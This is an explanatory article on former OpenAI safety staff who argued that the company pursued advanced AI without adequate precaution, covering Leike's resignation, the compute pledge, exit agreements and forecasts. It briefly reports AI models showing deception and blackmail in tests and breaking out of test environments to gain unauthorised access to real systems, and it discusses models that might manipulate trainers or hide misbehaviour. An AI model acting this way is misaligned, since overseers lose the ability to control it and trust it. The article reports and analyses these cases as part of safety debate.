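# Former OpenAI safety staff who argued the company proceeded without adequate precaution

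## What OpenAI said it did not know, and why Jan Leike resigned

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its stated mission is to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2024 several people who had worked on safety at OpenAI, including Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, left and said publicly that the company was not preparing for dangers it acknowledged. That June, current and former employees of AI companies published the "Right to Warn" letter, which asked for more freedom to speak about such dangers. A resignation and firings at OpenAI in autumn 2026 reopened the dispute.

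Much of the dispute concerns alignment, the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Developers can read a present-day chatbot's answers and correct the bad ones. That gets harder with superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, because people may be unable to tell good work from bad. The dispute is also about precaution, which means acting against a possible serious harm before there is proof that it will happen. All the accounts concern whether a company that says it does not know how to control advanced AI acts accordingly.

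### OpenAI's admissions

OpenAI's fullest early statement of its views is *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from February 2023. OpenAI acknowledged that some people in the field think the risks of AGI are fictitious, but promised to "operate as if these risks are existential". It did not think that society could or should stop AGI development forever. It proposed what it calls iterative deployment, in which it would release successive systems, watch for problems and improve safeguards in response. OpenAI argued that a gradual transition gives people and governments time to adapt, and reduces the number of situations in which developers have only one chance to get things right.

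OpenAI attached conditions to the plan. It said that safety progress should increase relative to progress in capabilities, and that it would "significantly change" its plans for continuous deployment if the balance between the benefits and harms of releasing models shifted. It also thought developers would probably need to coordinate a slowdown at critical moments.

Sam Altman, the chief executive, took the same message to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, saying, "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," according to CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* (2023). He was calmer in his written evidence, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), where he argued that the benefits of the tools already on the market "vastly outweigh the risks" and described more than six months of testing before the release of GPT-4, then the company's strongest model. He also conceded that OpenAI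 could not anticipate every abuse or failure, and suggested licensing or registration for models above a certain level of capability. Two weeks after the hearing, he signed a one-sentence statement that ranked "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists other signatories, including the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist.

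OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, written by Leike and Sutskever and published on 5 July 2023, said that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction. It also admitted that "we don't have a solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI". The reason it gave was that the main method of the time, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fails once people can no longer judge a model's answers. In that method, people rate the answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer.

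The announcement created the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, and gave it four years to solve the core technical problems. They planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human researcher, then have many copies of it do the rest. The team would use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, search the resulting model for bad behaviour and for warning signs in its internal workings, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them. This work takes a great deal of compute, the computing power used to train, run and study AI models.

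OpenAI has not withdrawn the admission since. Its *AI progress and recommendations*, published in November 2025, still described the risks of superintelligent systems as potentially catastrophic and called it obvious that nobody should deploy such systems "without being able to robustly align and control them". That rule covers only deployment and leaves open how far a company may go in building such systems first.

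### The argument the critics share

The former employees saw different things and asked for different things, but their complaints fit one argument:

1. OpenAI says that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm and that it lacks a way to prevent this.
2. Anyone who believed this would take certain steps.
3. OpenAI did not take them.
4. So OpenAI does not act on its stated uncertainty.

The "certain steps" differ in each case. Leike wanted more people and compute for safety. Kokotajlo expected the company to change course as AGI came closer, Saunders wanted it to find dangers before release, and the signatories of the letter wanted staff to be free to warn the public. The conclusion is about the company's conduct, so the argument can succeed even if nobody at OpenAI lied about what they feared.

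OpenAI can hardly dispute the first premise, because it wrote it. It can deny the third by showing that it did take the step in question, or it can deny the second. Perhaps someone who sincerely feared the technology would still release models, because people learn more from using them than from studying them, or would keep building because a less careful competitor would otherwise take the lead. People who agree entirely about the danger disagree about this, which makes the second premise the hardest to defend. Critics have a stronger argument when OpenAI itself promised to take the missing step, because they then don't need a theory of what a prudent company would do. Leike's case comes closest to this.

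### Leike's posts of 17 May 2024

Leike joined OpenAI in 2021 and was its head of alignment and co-leader of the Superalignment team. He resigned in the same week as Sutskever and explained why in a series of posts on X on 17 May 2024. CNN (2024) reported that he had reached "a breaking point" with the company's leadership.

Leike's first claim was that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's "core priorities for quite some time". He is a good witness to that disagreement because he was a party to it, but the disagreement alone does not show which side was right.

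He then wrote that for some months his team had been "sailing against the wind", sometimes "struggling for compute", and finding its research harder and harder to get done. This too is a first-hand account from the person who ran the team, and it is the claim in the thread that others were best placed to confirm or contradict. It is also modest, since Leike wrote "sometimes" and "the past few months", gave no figures, and did not mention the company's public promise of compute.

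In his third claim, Leike turned from what he had seen to his opinion that much more of the company's effort should go into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring, preparedness, safety, resistance to attack, alignment, confidentiality and effects on society. He was "concerned we aren't on a trajectory to get there". Most of these areas lay outside Leike's own team, which makes it harder to discount his judgement as that of a department head who wanted more for his department. He was also worried about the next models as well as some remote superintelligence.

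Leike's sharpest criticism in the thread was that safety had for years "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had worked among the executives and could see how the company weighed launches against safety concerns, but he did not name a specific launch, skipped test or overruled objection. Outsiders cannot inspect the years of experience behind his claim, so how much weight they should give it depends on how far they trust his judgement.

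Leike called building machines smarter than people "an inherently dangerous endeavor", but he did not ask OpenAI to stop. He wrote that the company had to become "a safety-first AGI company" and ended by urging its staff to bring that about.

### The pledge of a fifth of the compute

When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, it promised that over the following four years it would devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to working out how to align superintelligence. The promise covered only compute secured by July 2023, and the company's total was bound to grow, so OpenAI was committing less than a fifth of its computing power, though people often shortened the promise to that.

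Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023. A fifth of that is 20 units, which spread evenly over four years is 5 units a year, or 5% of the original stock. If the company's compute then grew fourfold, to 400 units, those 5 units would be 1.25% of the total. On a more generous reading, with 20 units in each of the four years, the share would still fall from 20% to 5%.

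Four days after Leike's posts, Fortune magazine published an investigation, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told the magazine that the team never received the promised compute or anything close to it. It got a much smaller share of the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also ask for extra capacity between those reviews, but the sources said that management routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Fortune. The team did publish research in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

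Five of Kahn's sources supported Leike's account and said access to compute got worse after November 2023, when the board fired Altman, with Sutskever's vote, and then took him back. Sutskever never returned to work, so the team lost the only member with enough standing to win arguments over its budget. Another source said the trouble had been there from the start. All of them spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs or their vested equity, the share in the company that an employee has already earned. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time put that equity at risk for anyone who criticised the company.

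Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the team whom OpenAI had fired that spring, said publicly that the company had broken its promise. The promise's wording makes it hard to say whether that is strictly true. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of it in the fourth. Leike resigned ten months after the promise, when spreading the 20% evenly over four years would have required only about 4% of the July 2023 stock of compute. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI could have given the team very little by then and still kept its word. The refusals are harder to explain, because a company that intended to hand over a fifth of its 2023 compute within four years had little reason to keep turning down requests from a team that was nowhere near that amount.

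In the summer of 2024, OpenAI offered a different defence, telling a group of US senators that the 20% was a commitment to safety work across the company, not to a single team. The 2023 announcement partly supports this. In it, OpenAI called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute to aligning superintelligence. But it described work on the safety of ChatGPT and other current products as separate, with the new effort coming "in addition to" that work. If the 20% can include filtering abuse out of a chatbot, OpenAI can meet it with work it would need to do anyway to sell the product. Only the company's own records of its compute use could show whether it has kept even this broader promise.

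### The reply, and what became of the team

Altman first responded by agreeing with Leike that "we have a lot more to do" and saying the company was committed to doing it. A day later he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a longer statement. They cited the work done to release GPT-4 safely and the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's written policy for testing models for severe risks and deciding which safeguards a release needs. They accepted that the future would be harder than the past and that the company's safety work had to grow with the stakes of each release. They were not sure when OpenAI would meet its own safety standard for future releases, and wrote that they would accept delays. They added that there was "no proven playbook" for the path to AGI, so they wanted a tight feedback loop and rigorous testing.

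This answers the second premise but does not address the third. Altman and Brockman described what they thought a careful developer does when it lacks a theory of control: it tests its current model, releases it with safeguards and learns from the results. Saunders later took up the question of whether this finds dangers early enough. The statement is a coherent defence of iterative deployment, but it hardly answers Leike's most concrete complaint, because the two men did not mention compute, the 20% or the refused requests.

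By then OpenAI had disbanded the Superalignment team. It told the remaining members, about 25 people according to Kahn, that they would move to other parts of the company. John Schulman, another cofounder, took over the alignment research, then left for Anthropic in August 2024. That October OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness group, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. A Mission Alignment team, set up in September 2024, lasted until February 2026. Neither group had the Superalignment team's research task or a public promise of compute.

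OpenAI dissolved the safety team less than a quarter of the way into the pledge's four years, and the team was the only recipient whose share anyone could have counted. The company may have had good reasons. Researchers who work beside the people training the models may influence them more than a separate group does, and alignment research at OpenAI did continue in other teams.

### Leike at Anthropic, and Coxon's complaint about both companies

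Eleven days after his posts, Leike announced that he was joining Anthropic, a competitor that former OpenAI staff had founded in 2021. The Verge's *OpenAI researcher who resigned over safety concerns joins Anthropic* reported that he would work on much the same problems as before, including how people can supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot easily check.

The most prominent critic of OpenAI's safety culture soon had a professional interest in a rival that advertised its own. That interest does little to weaken his account of the trouble over compute, which five of Fortune's sources confirmed. It is a stronger reason for caution about his remark on shiny products, which rests on his word. Leike's new employer also builds the most advanced models it can, so he objected to how OpenAI divided its effort and had no objection in principle to building such systems before anyone knows how to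 control them.

Leike's later statements have been more hopeful than his posts of 2024. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, a model that had shown deception and blackmail in tests. Speaking for Anthropic, Leike said of the finished version, "I think we ended up in a really good spot," but warned that more capable models also gain the abilities they would need to deceive (Axios, *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail*, 2025). But in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he recalled being "pretty nervous" earlier in 2025 and writing an internal memo about it, which he now thought had aged badly.

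A run of test results changed his mind. In Anthropic's automated audits, one AI system tries to draw a model into misbehaving, for instance by telling it that a shutdown is imminent, and another AI system scores the outcome. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved a great deal within six months in 2025, and fairly simple changes to their training had large effects. Leike called the measure very imperfect, though the best available. He also reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Anthropic's best model of the time. If his 2024 posts are read as a forecast that OpenAI's next models would come out worse, this result counts against it.

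The question in 2023, however, was how to align superintelligence, and Leike reported no solution to that. He wrote that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because they could read and understand what the models produced. Aligning systems whose output people could not understand remained "an unsolved problem". Anthropic's team had spent much of 2025 working on how to supervise tasks with no clear right answer and had made little progress. Leike still favoured the approach he and Sutskever had proposed at OpenAI, which was to build an AI system that does alignment research as well as people do, and he now thought such a system was in sight. He also thought that AI had begun to automate AI research, which might leave little time. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, an overview from early 2026, found other researchers who had grown more optimistic, including one who had left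 the field because he expected current methods to suffice. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, agreed with Leike that the hard part was still ahead.

That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed about a week apart that some of their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 with a post on X. He wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly," and accused both of racing towards self-improving AI and "gambling with our lives".

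Coxon had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, so he had helped to build the systems. He could observe what his colleagues believed and how they justified carrying on, but his statement that the systems will soon be superhuman and able to "hack anything" is a prediction. He had less to gain than Leike because he was leaving the industry and, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Neither company immediately answered requests for comment from the Associated Press, whose report Fortune carried. Anthropic had recently said that it was acting to put safety before speed when the two conflict, but The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) noted that the company had dropped a pledge to halt development if it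 could not control the risks.

Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, responded that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Stanciuc (2026) quotes the exchange in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. OpenAI had made nearly the same admission three years earlier, before Leike left it for Anthropic. Hubinger's willingness to say that his employer has no such plan is hard to reconcile with sceptics' long-held suspicion that these warnings are a way of making the products sound powerful.

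Stanciuc reports Coxon as arguing that the safety work at both companies is too weak for the pressure it is under, though Coxon did not call it a sham. In his account, researchers who see the hazards clearly carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. This is the competitive objection to the second premise, and Coxon no longer accepted that objection. If the objection is sound, a company can sincerely fear what it is building and build it anyway, and Leike's complaint about priorities would apply to some degree to any company in the race. Coxon concluded that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

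## Daniel Kokotajlo: the change of course that did not come, and the price of speaking

Daniel Kokotajlo objected to the direction of the whole company, while Jan Leike complained about what his own team lacked. Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, studying how companies and governments should handle advanced AI, and resigned in April 2024, a month before Leike. He said at the time that he left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI", as quoted in the newsletter *AI #60*.

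Kokotajlo said more in a statement on X on 4 June 2024, which the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in full in *OpenAI #8*. He wrote that he had taken the job hoping OpenAI would put "much more" into safety research as its models improved, "but OpenAI never made this pivot". He added that colleagues began to leave once they realized this, and that he was neither the first nor the last to do so.

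### A claim about a trend

Leike's complaint about compute could be true of just a few bad months, but Kokotajlo's is about change over several years, so no single figure can prove it. Testing it would require comparing the compute and staff OpenAI devoted to long-term safety research at two or more dates with the growth of the company and its models' abilities.

The answer may also depend on whether one counts safety researchers or their share of the staff. Suppose a company has 20 safety researchers among 400 employees and grows to 40 among 1,600. The number of safety researchers has doubled, but their share has halved, from 5% to 2.5%. Kokotajlo's hope for "much more" investment could refer to either measure. Under OpenAI's own standard of February 2023, safety had to progress faster than capabilities, so safety research that only kept pace with the company's other work would not be enough.

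Kokotajlo's statement contains no figures. The most useful one to emerge since comes from an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who worked on the Superalignment team or closely with it told the magazine that the team received between 1% and 2% of OpenAI's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping better hardware for profitable work, which the company disputes. The figure doesn't show whether the team's share was growing, but even if it had risen from nothing, 1% or 2% is hard to call a pivot.

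Kokotajlo's complaint also depends partly on a forecast that AGI was near. He wanted OpenAI to change course before AGI arrived, and the company could have answered in 2024 that AGI was still too far off to require the change.

### The talk with Altman and the test in India

Kokotajlo's most direct evidence is a 2023 conversation in which he told Altman that OpenAI should "pivot to safety" and put more time and resources into guarding against AI's risks, and less into charging ahead with better models. Kokotajlo told The New York Times that Altman claimed to agree, but that nothing much changed. He heard Altman's answer first-hand, but his knowledge of what followed is less complete, since a governance researcher does not see every budget decision. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, replied that the company was proud of its "track record providing the most capable and safest A.I. systems"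 and welcomed rigorous debate. Mowshowitz called this a non-response. Altman may just have been polite, but if he meant what he said, he accepted that a pivot was the right step, and the only question left is whether OpenAI took it.

Other people can confirm that the test in India took place. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review powerful models before their first release, and Microsoft says GPT-4 went through this review. But in 2022, before GPT-4 was public, Microsoft tested it on Bing users in India without the board's approval. *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024) described this as a premature deployment "in direct violation of OpenAI's internal safety procedures".

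Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw at first told The New York Times that the tests had not involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Microsoft had also run older chat tests in India, which began in late 2020 and used "earlier models", according to a company statement quoted in Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*.

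The New Yorker reported that OpenAI's directors learned of the breach when an employee asked one of them, Tasha McCauley, about it as she left a board meeting, and that Altman had not mentioned it in many hours of briefing. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* summarises a similar, earlier account in The Wall Street Journal. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, told The New Yorker that the matter "just was kind of completely ignored".

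It is less clear how far this counts against OpenAI. Madhyamam Online reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead, so the original lapse was mostly Microsoft's. But OpenAI was responsible for its own response. Its chief executive did not tell the board, and Hilton saw little reaction. A company that relies on checks before release because it has no theory of how to control its systems should take a missed check seriously, even if nobody is harmed. Still, one episode from 2022 cannot show how the company's priorities were changing.

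### Counting the people who left

In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Fortune that OpenAI's AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 people to about 16. In *Exodus at OpenAI*, Goldman (2024) names Leike, Sutskever and eight others who had left, including John Schulman, Collin Burns and Jeffrey Wu. If Kokotajlo's count includes all ten, they make up most of the roughly 14 departures it implies.

The count is Kokotajlo's own estimate, and the article does not explain whom he classed as AGI safety staff. He had left four months earlier, though he still had friends doing this work at OpenAI. The figure also leaves out people who changed jobs inside the company, and he acknowledged that some former Superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. OpenAI had other employees working on the safety of its current models. In May it had created a committee to make recommendations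 on safety and security, and in August it named Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI security, to its board. OpenAI's spokesperson did not challenge Kokotajlo's numbers, and gave Fortune almost the same sentence about the company's track record that Held had used in June.

Kokotajlo's explanation of the departures is more speculative than the count. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he told Goldman. He suspected that many of them shared his view that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready for it, but he could not speak for all of them. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what was fit to publish. The article names no paper that the company blocked. He dated the turning point to November 2023, when Altman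 returned and three directors focused on AGI safety lost their seats, though he had no access to what went on behind the scenes.

Prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought that AGI was decades away and that talk of a threat to humanity was overblown, so they would have seen little harm in a smaller AGI safety staff. OpenAI could not easily make the same argument, because it had itself published fears of such a threat.

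### How the exit agreement worked

Until May 2024, OpenAI's contracts made it expensive for former employees to say such things. The company paid its staff partly in units that gave them a claim on future profits, and for many employees these were worth more than their salaries. When they joined, employees signed papers that required them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving. Anyone who missed the deadline would lose their units, including vested equity.

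A general release is normally an agreement by both sides to drop legal claims against each other. Few recruits gave the clause much thought. When they resigned, however, OpenAI presented them with a long contract that included a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. The contract also forbade them to reveal that the agreement existed.

OpenAI had a second source of leverage because people could sell their units only at sales that the company organised, and it decided who could take part. In at least two of these sales, former employees could sell up to $2 million worth and current employees up to $10 million, according to CNBC reporting that Mowshowitz quotes. Even people who had signed therefore had a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

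Kokotajlo refused to sign and told OpenAI that he did not think the policy was ethical. The company accepted his decision. TIME valued the equity at stake at about $2 million. In an online discussion started by the user simeon_c, Kokotajlo estimated that it was about 85% of his family's net worth, and added that they were "doing fine". He wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI, though he was not yet sure what he would say. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined, which may be why his public statements contain so little internal detail.

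The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the agreements in Vox the week Leike resigned. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to vested equity, and that OpenAI had never taken any back. He said the company had been fixing its exit paperwork for about a month, and invited worried former employees to contact him. Kokotajlo welcomed the promise to change but found it concerning that the company had "only course-corrected under public pressure", and that leaders who had signed off on the policies claimed not to know about them.

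OpenAI then emailed former employees, but the wording varied. Some emails released the recipient from the non-disparagement clause. Others said only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which leaves it in existence. Beth Barnes, who had gone on to work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, pointed out that changes to her agreement required a document signed by both parties, so she did not know what legal force an email had. Jeremy Schlatter asked OpenAI for permission before announcing his release, because the agreement itself was secret. Piper was nevertheless "quite confident" that OpenAI had withdrawn the contract widely, although people who had signed before 2019 sometimes had to ask. Mowshowitz collected these accounts in June 2024.

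OpenAI eventually restored Kokotajlo's equity, according to Lawrence Lessig, the lawyer who represented him and ten other OpenAI employees without charge.

### What earlier silence was worth

Because of the agreements, the silence of OpenAI's former employees before May 2024 is much weaker evidence that they had little to complain about than an outsider could have assumed at the time. Suppose a contented former employee stays quiet 95% of the time and a worried one 50% of the time. Silence is then 1.9 times as likely from the contented person as from the worried one, which makes it modest evidence of contentment. If a contract raises the worried person's figure to 90%, the ratio drops to about 1.06, and silence is almost no evidence of contentment.

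Pressures other than the contract also kept people quiet. Barnes wrote that financial penalties had never affected her decisions. She thought confidentiality agreements, AI companies' informal power over researchers' careers, and the wish to be seen as neutral experts did more to discourage criticism. Piper observed that the overwhelming majority of those who received a release email did not immediately comment in public. Some may have had nothing alarming to report, and others may have felt the pressures Barnes described.

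The episode weakens the defence Altman and Brockman gave that same month, which relied on a tight feedback loop. Former employees were some of the people best able to tell the public when that loop was failing, and OpenAI had been making them choose between speaking and keeping their pay. The episode is not evidence that any OpenAI model was unsafe, since a company can treat departing staff badly and still test its products well.

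### Asking for regulation and opposing SB 1047

Kokotajlo and William Saunders wrote their letter of 22 August 2024 to California's governor and legislative leaders, who were about to decide on SB 1047, a bill OpenAI opposed. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to publish a safety and security protocol. It would also have protected employees who told the state's attorney general about an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed penalties if a company misled the public and this led to harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

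The two men accused their former employer of inconsistency. Altman had called for government intervention before Congress and had said that OpenAI would "aggressively support all regulation", they wrote, but "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it". They argued that OpenAI had already agreed to most of the bill's requirements in voluntary commitments to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. The main difference was that the bill would make companies show the public that they were keeping their commitments. Saunders and Kokotajlo contrasted OpenAI's opposition with the response of Anthropic, which had asked for changes, got some of them and then judged the bill likely to do more good than harm.

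OpenAI said such rules belong at the federal level and warned that the bill would drive AI developers out of California. Saunders and Kokotajlo called that fear contrived, because the bill applied to anyone doing business in the state, wherever they were based. They also replied that the existing federal proposals did not protect whistleblowers and would not stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. They did not expect Congress to act in time, and noted that if it did, federal law could override California's.

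The charge of hypocrisy is only partly fair. Altman had argued for licensing before the US Senate in 2023, and a company can sincerely want one national law while objecting to a different one in each state. But licensing would have been a heavier burden than publishing a safety protocol, so OpenAI could hardly complain that SB 1047 asked for too much. And preferring a federal law is weak precaution when no such law is coming. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

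Kokotajlo, who was speaking about his own field, told Goldman that OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 was "a betrayal of the plan that we had as of 2022". As he described it, OpenAI and others in the industry would evaluate the long-term risks of AGI, get companies to commit voluntarily to responses when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, and then offer the results as a template for legislation. SB 1047 was close to that last step. OpenAI's opposition is therefore better evidence than the Indian test for his claim that the company did not change course, because it can be compared with what OpenAI's staff had intended two years earlier.

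### The forecasts behind the complaint

After leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo turned to forecasting with the AI Futures Project. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the group's best-known work, describes how superhuman AI might arrive, with one ending in which developers slow down and another in which they race. When it was published, Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In August 2026 Kokotajlo still gave only a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. The group uses that term for roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones.

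Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo and his co-authors all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They published in a hurry and warned of possible errors in their modelling, and METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. Even so, the scenario has, if anything, underestimated this acceleration so far, and the view that AGI is decades away looks much weaker than it did when Kokotajlo resigned.

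Other forecasters have moved in the same direction. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and wants a pause. Many remain sceptical. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave a 10–20% chance of a runaway acceleration in AI research over the next three years, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%.

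Kokotajlo's criticism now extends well beyond OpenAI. In that discussion he said that "unless we substantially slow down the AI companies", people will probably lose control and misaligned AIs will be "running the show in a couple years", though he rejected Patel's suggestion that he expects everyone to be dead within a few years. The accuracy of his forecasts about the speed of AI research does not show that he is right about how the resulting systems will behave. But the speed matters a great deal to his original complaint. If AI research becomes fully automatic in 2027, OpenAI needed to start its pivot at about the time he resigned, but if that happens in 2040, Erdil's median date, the company would still have years to make it.

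## William Saunders and David Robinson: finding dangers before release or after

In May 2024, Altman and Brockman defended OpenAI by saying that it tests a model, releases it with safeguards and learns from the results. William Saunders and David Robinson both worked inside that process and came to doubt that it would find dangers in time. Saunders spent three years at OpenAI on the team that became Superalignment and resigned in February 2024, before Kokotajlo and Leike. Robinson oversaw the company's safety reports until he quit in autumn 2026.

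Saunders testified under oath at a US Senate hearing on 17 September 2024. His testimony includes first-hand observations, opinions and forecasts, which deserve different amounts of trust.

### What Saunders saw

Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, told the senators that OpenAI had neglected its internal security. He said its controls were so weak for long periods that he or hundreds of other engineers could have stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He did not say that anyone had done so. His claim about security is the easiest in the testimony to check, because he was one of the people with access and OpenAI's security staff would know whether he was right.

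Iterative deployment offers little help with this danger. A company can withdraw a product that behaves badly, but it cannot recall a stolen copy.

Saunders also described working on the control problem. The Superalignment team was supposed to find methods that would still work on more capable systems, which might manipulate the people who train them or hide their misbehaviour until after release. "We had to figure it out as we went along," he said, calling this "a terrifying prospect when catastrophic harm is possible".

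OpenAI had already said publicly that it had no solution. Saunders, who worked on the problem, testified that his team was improvising, which suggests that the company wasn't keeping a better plan private. He added that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed, which fits what Fortune's sources said about compute.

### Rigour and the dangers that tests can miss

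Saunders's main criticism was that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". This is a judgement, and he did not name the launches he had in mind. He also credited the company with having "pioneered aspects of this testing".

Saunders's own example is partly favourable to OpenAI. A few days before the hearing, the company had announced its o1 model, which he described as the first to show steps towards biological weapons risk because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI's testing had detected this, but Saunders saw "a real risk" that the company would miss important dangerous capabilities in later models. This prediction is hard to check, because a missed capability stays unknown until a person or the model uses it.

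Saunders also thought it plausible that someone could build AGI "in as little as three years", or by September 2027. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director who testified beside him, said that many people inside the leading companies thought they might reach AGI in 10 or 20 years, and some in one to three (Hendrix 2024, *Transcript*). Saunders's estimate was therefore among the shorter ones in 2024. It looks less extreme now that Kokotajlo's group expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

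Toner also saw this inconsistency in the debate over regulation. AI companies often say that the science of AI safety is too young for rules. She paraphrased this as an admission that they cannot reliably tell when their systems will be smarter than people or ensure they won't cause massive harm, while profit and competition drive the companies' decisions. She thought this was a poor reason for governments to delay regulation.

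In interviews in 2024, Saunders compared the Titanic with the Apollo programme and feared that OpenAI was more like the Titanic. The ship had watertight compartments but too few lifeboats. NASA had prepared for serious failure, and when an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13, the crew got home because there were backup systems and people who knew how to improvise with them. OpenAI could also draw on the comparison, since NASA learned from disaster too, redesigning the Apollo capsule after a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test in 1967.

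Saunders asked the senators to require outside testing both before and after deployment, with the results shared, so he did not reject learning from use. He also asked them to create an independent oversight body. He doubted OpenAI's own improvements would be ready in time, and said the whole industry had incentives to hurry.

### Robinson's complaint about culture

Two years later, Robinson made a similar complaint in "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", an essay The Atlantic published on 3 October 2026, two days after it became public that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. He had spent three and a half years at the company, helped to draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models, according to *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Express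 Tribune. He had also led the drafting of the framework's current version.

Although Robinson had written the rules, he did not mainly ask for better ones. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarises his view as that the problem is the culture rather than a missing rule. Robinson called his former colleagues smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. But he wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed".

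Robinson's main argument concerned iterative deployment. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", but that the stakes of the inevitable failures grow as the technology becomes more capable, as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports. This method is bound to fail periodically because the company learns from its failures. Robinson thought this acceptable for an early chatbot, but now thought that a mistake might leave nobody with a chance to try again, so companies had to get things nearly right the first time.

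He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, with several layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do." He said he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft, reactors or the financial system safe. He could speak first-hand only about the people he met, and OpenAI may have employed such people elsewhere, but it is still telling that he never met one in three and a half years of safety work.

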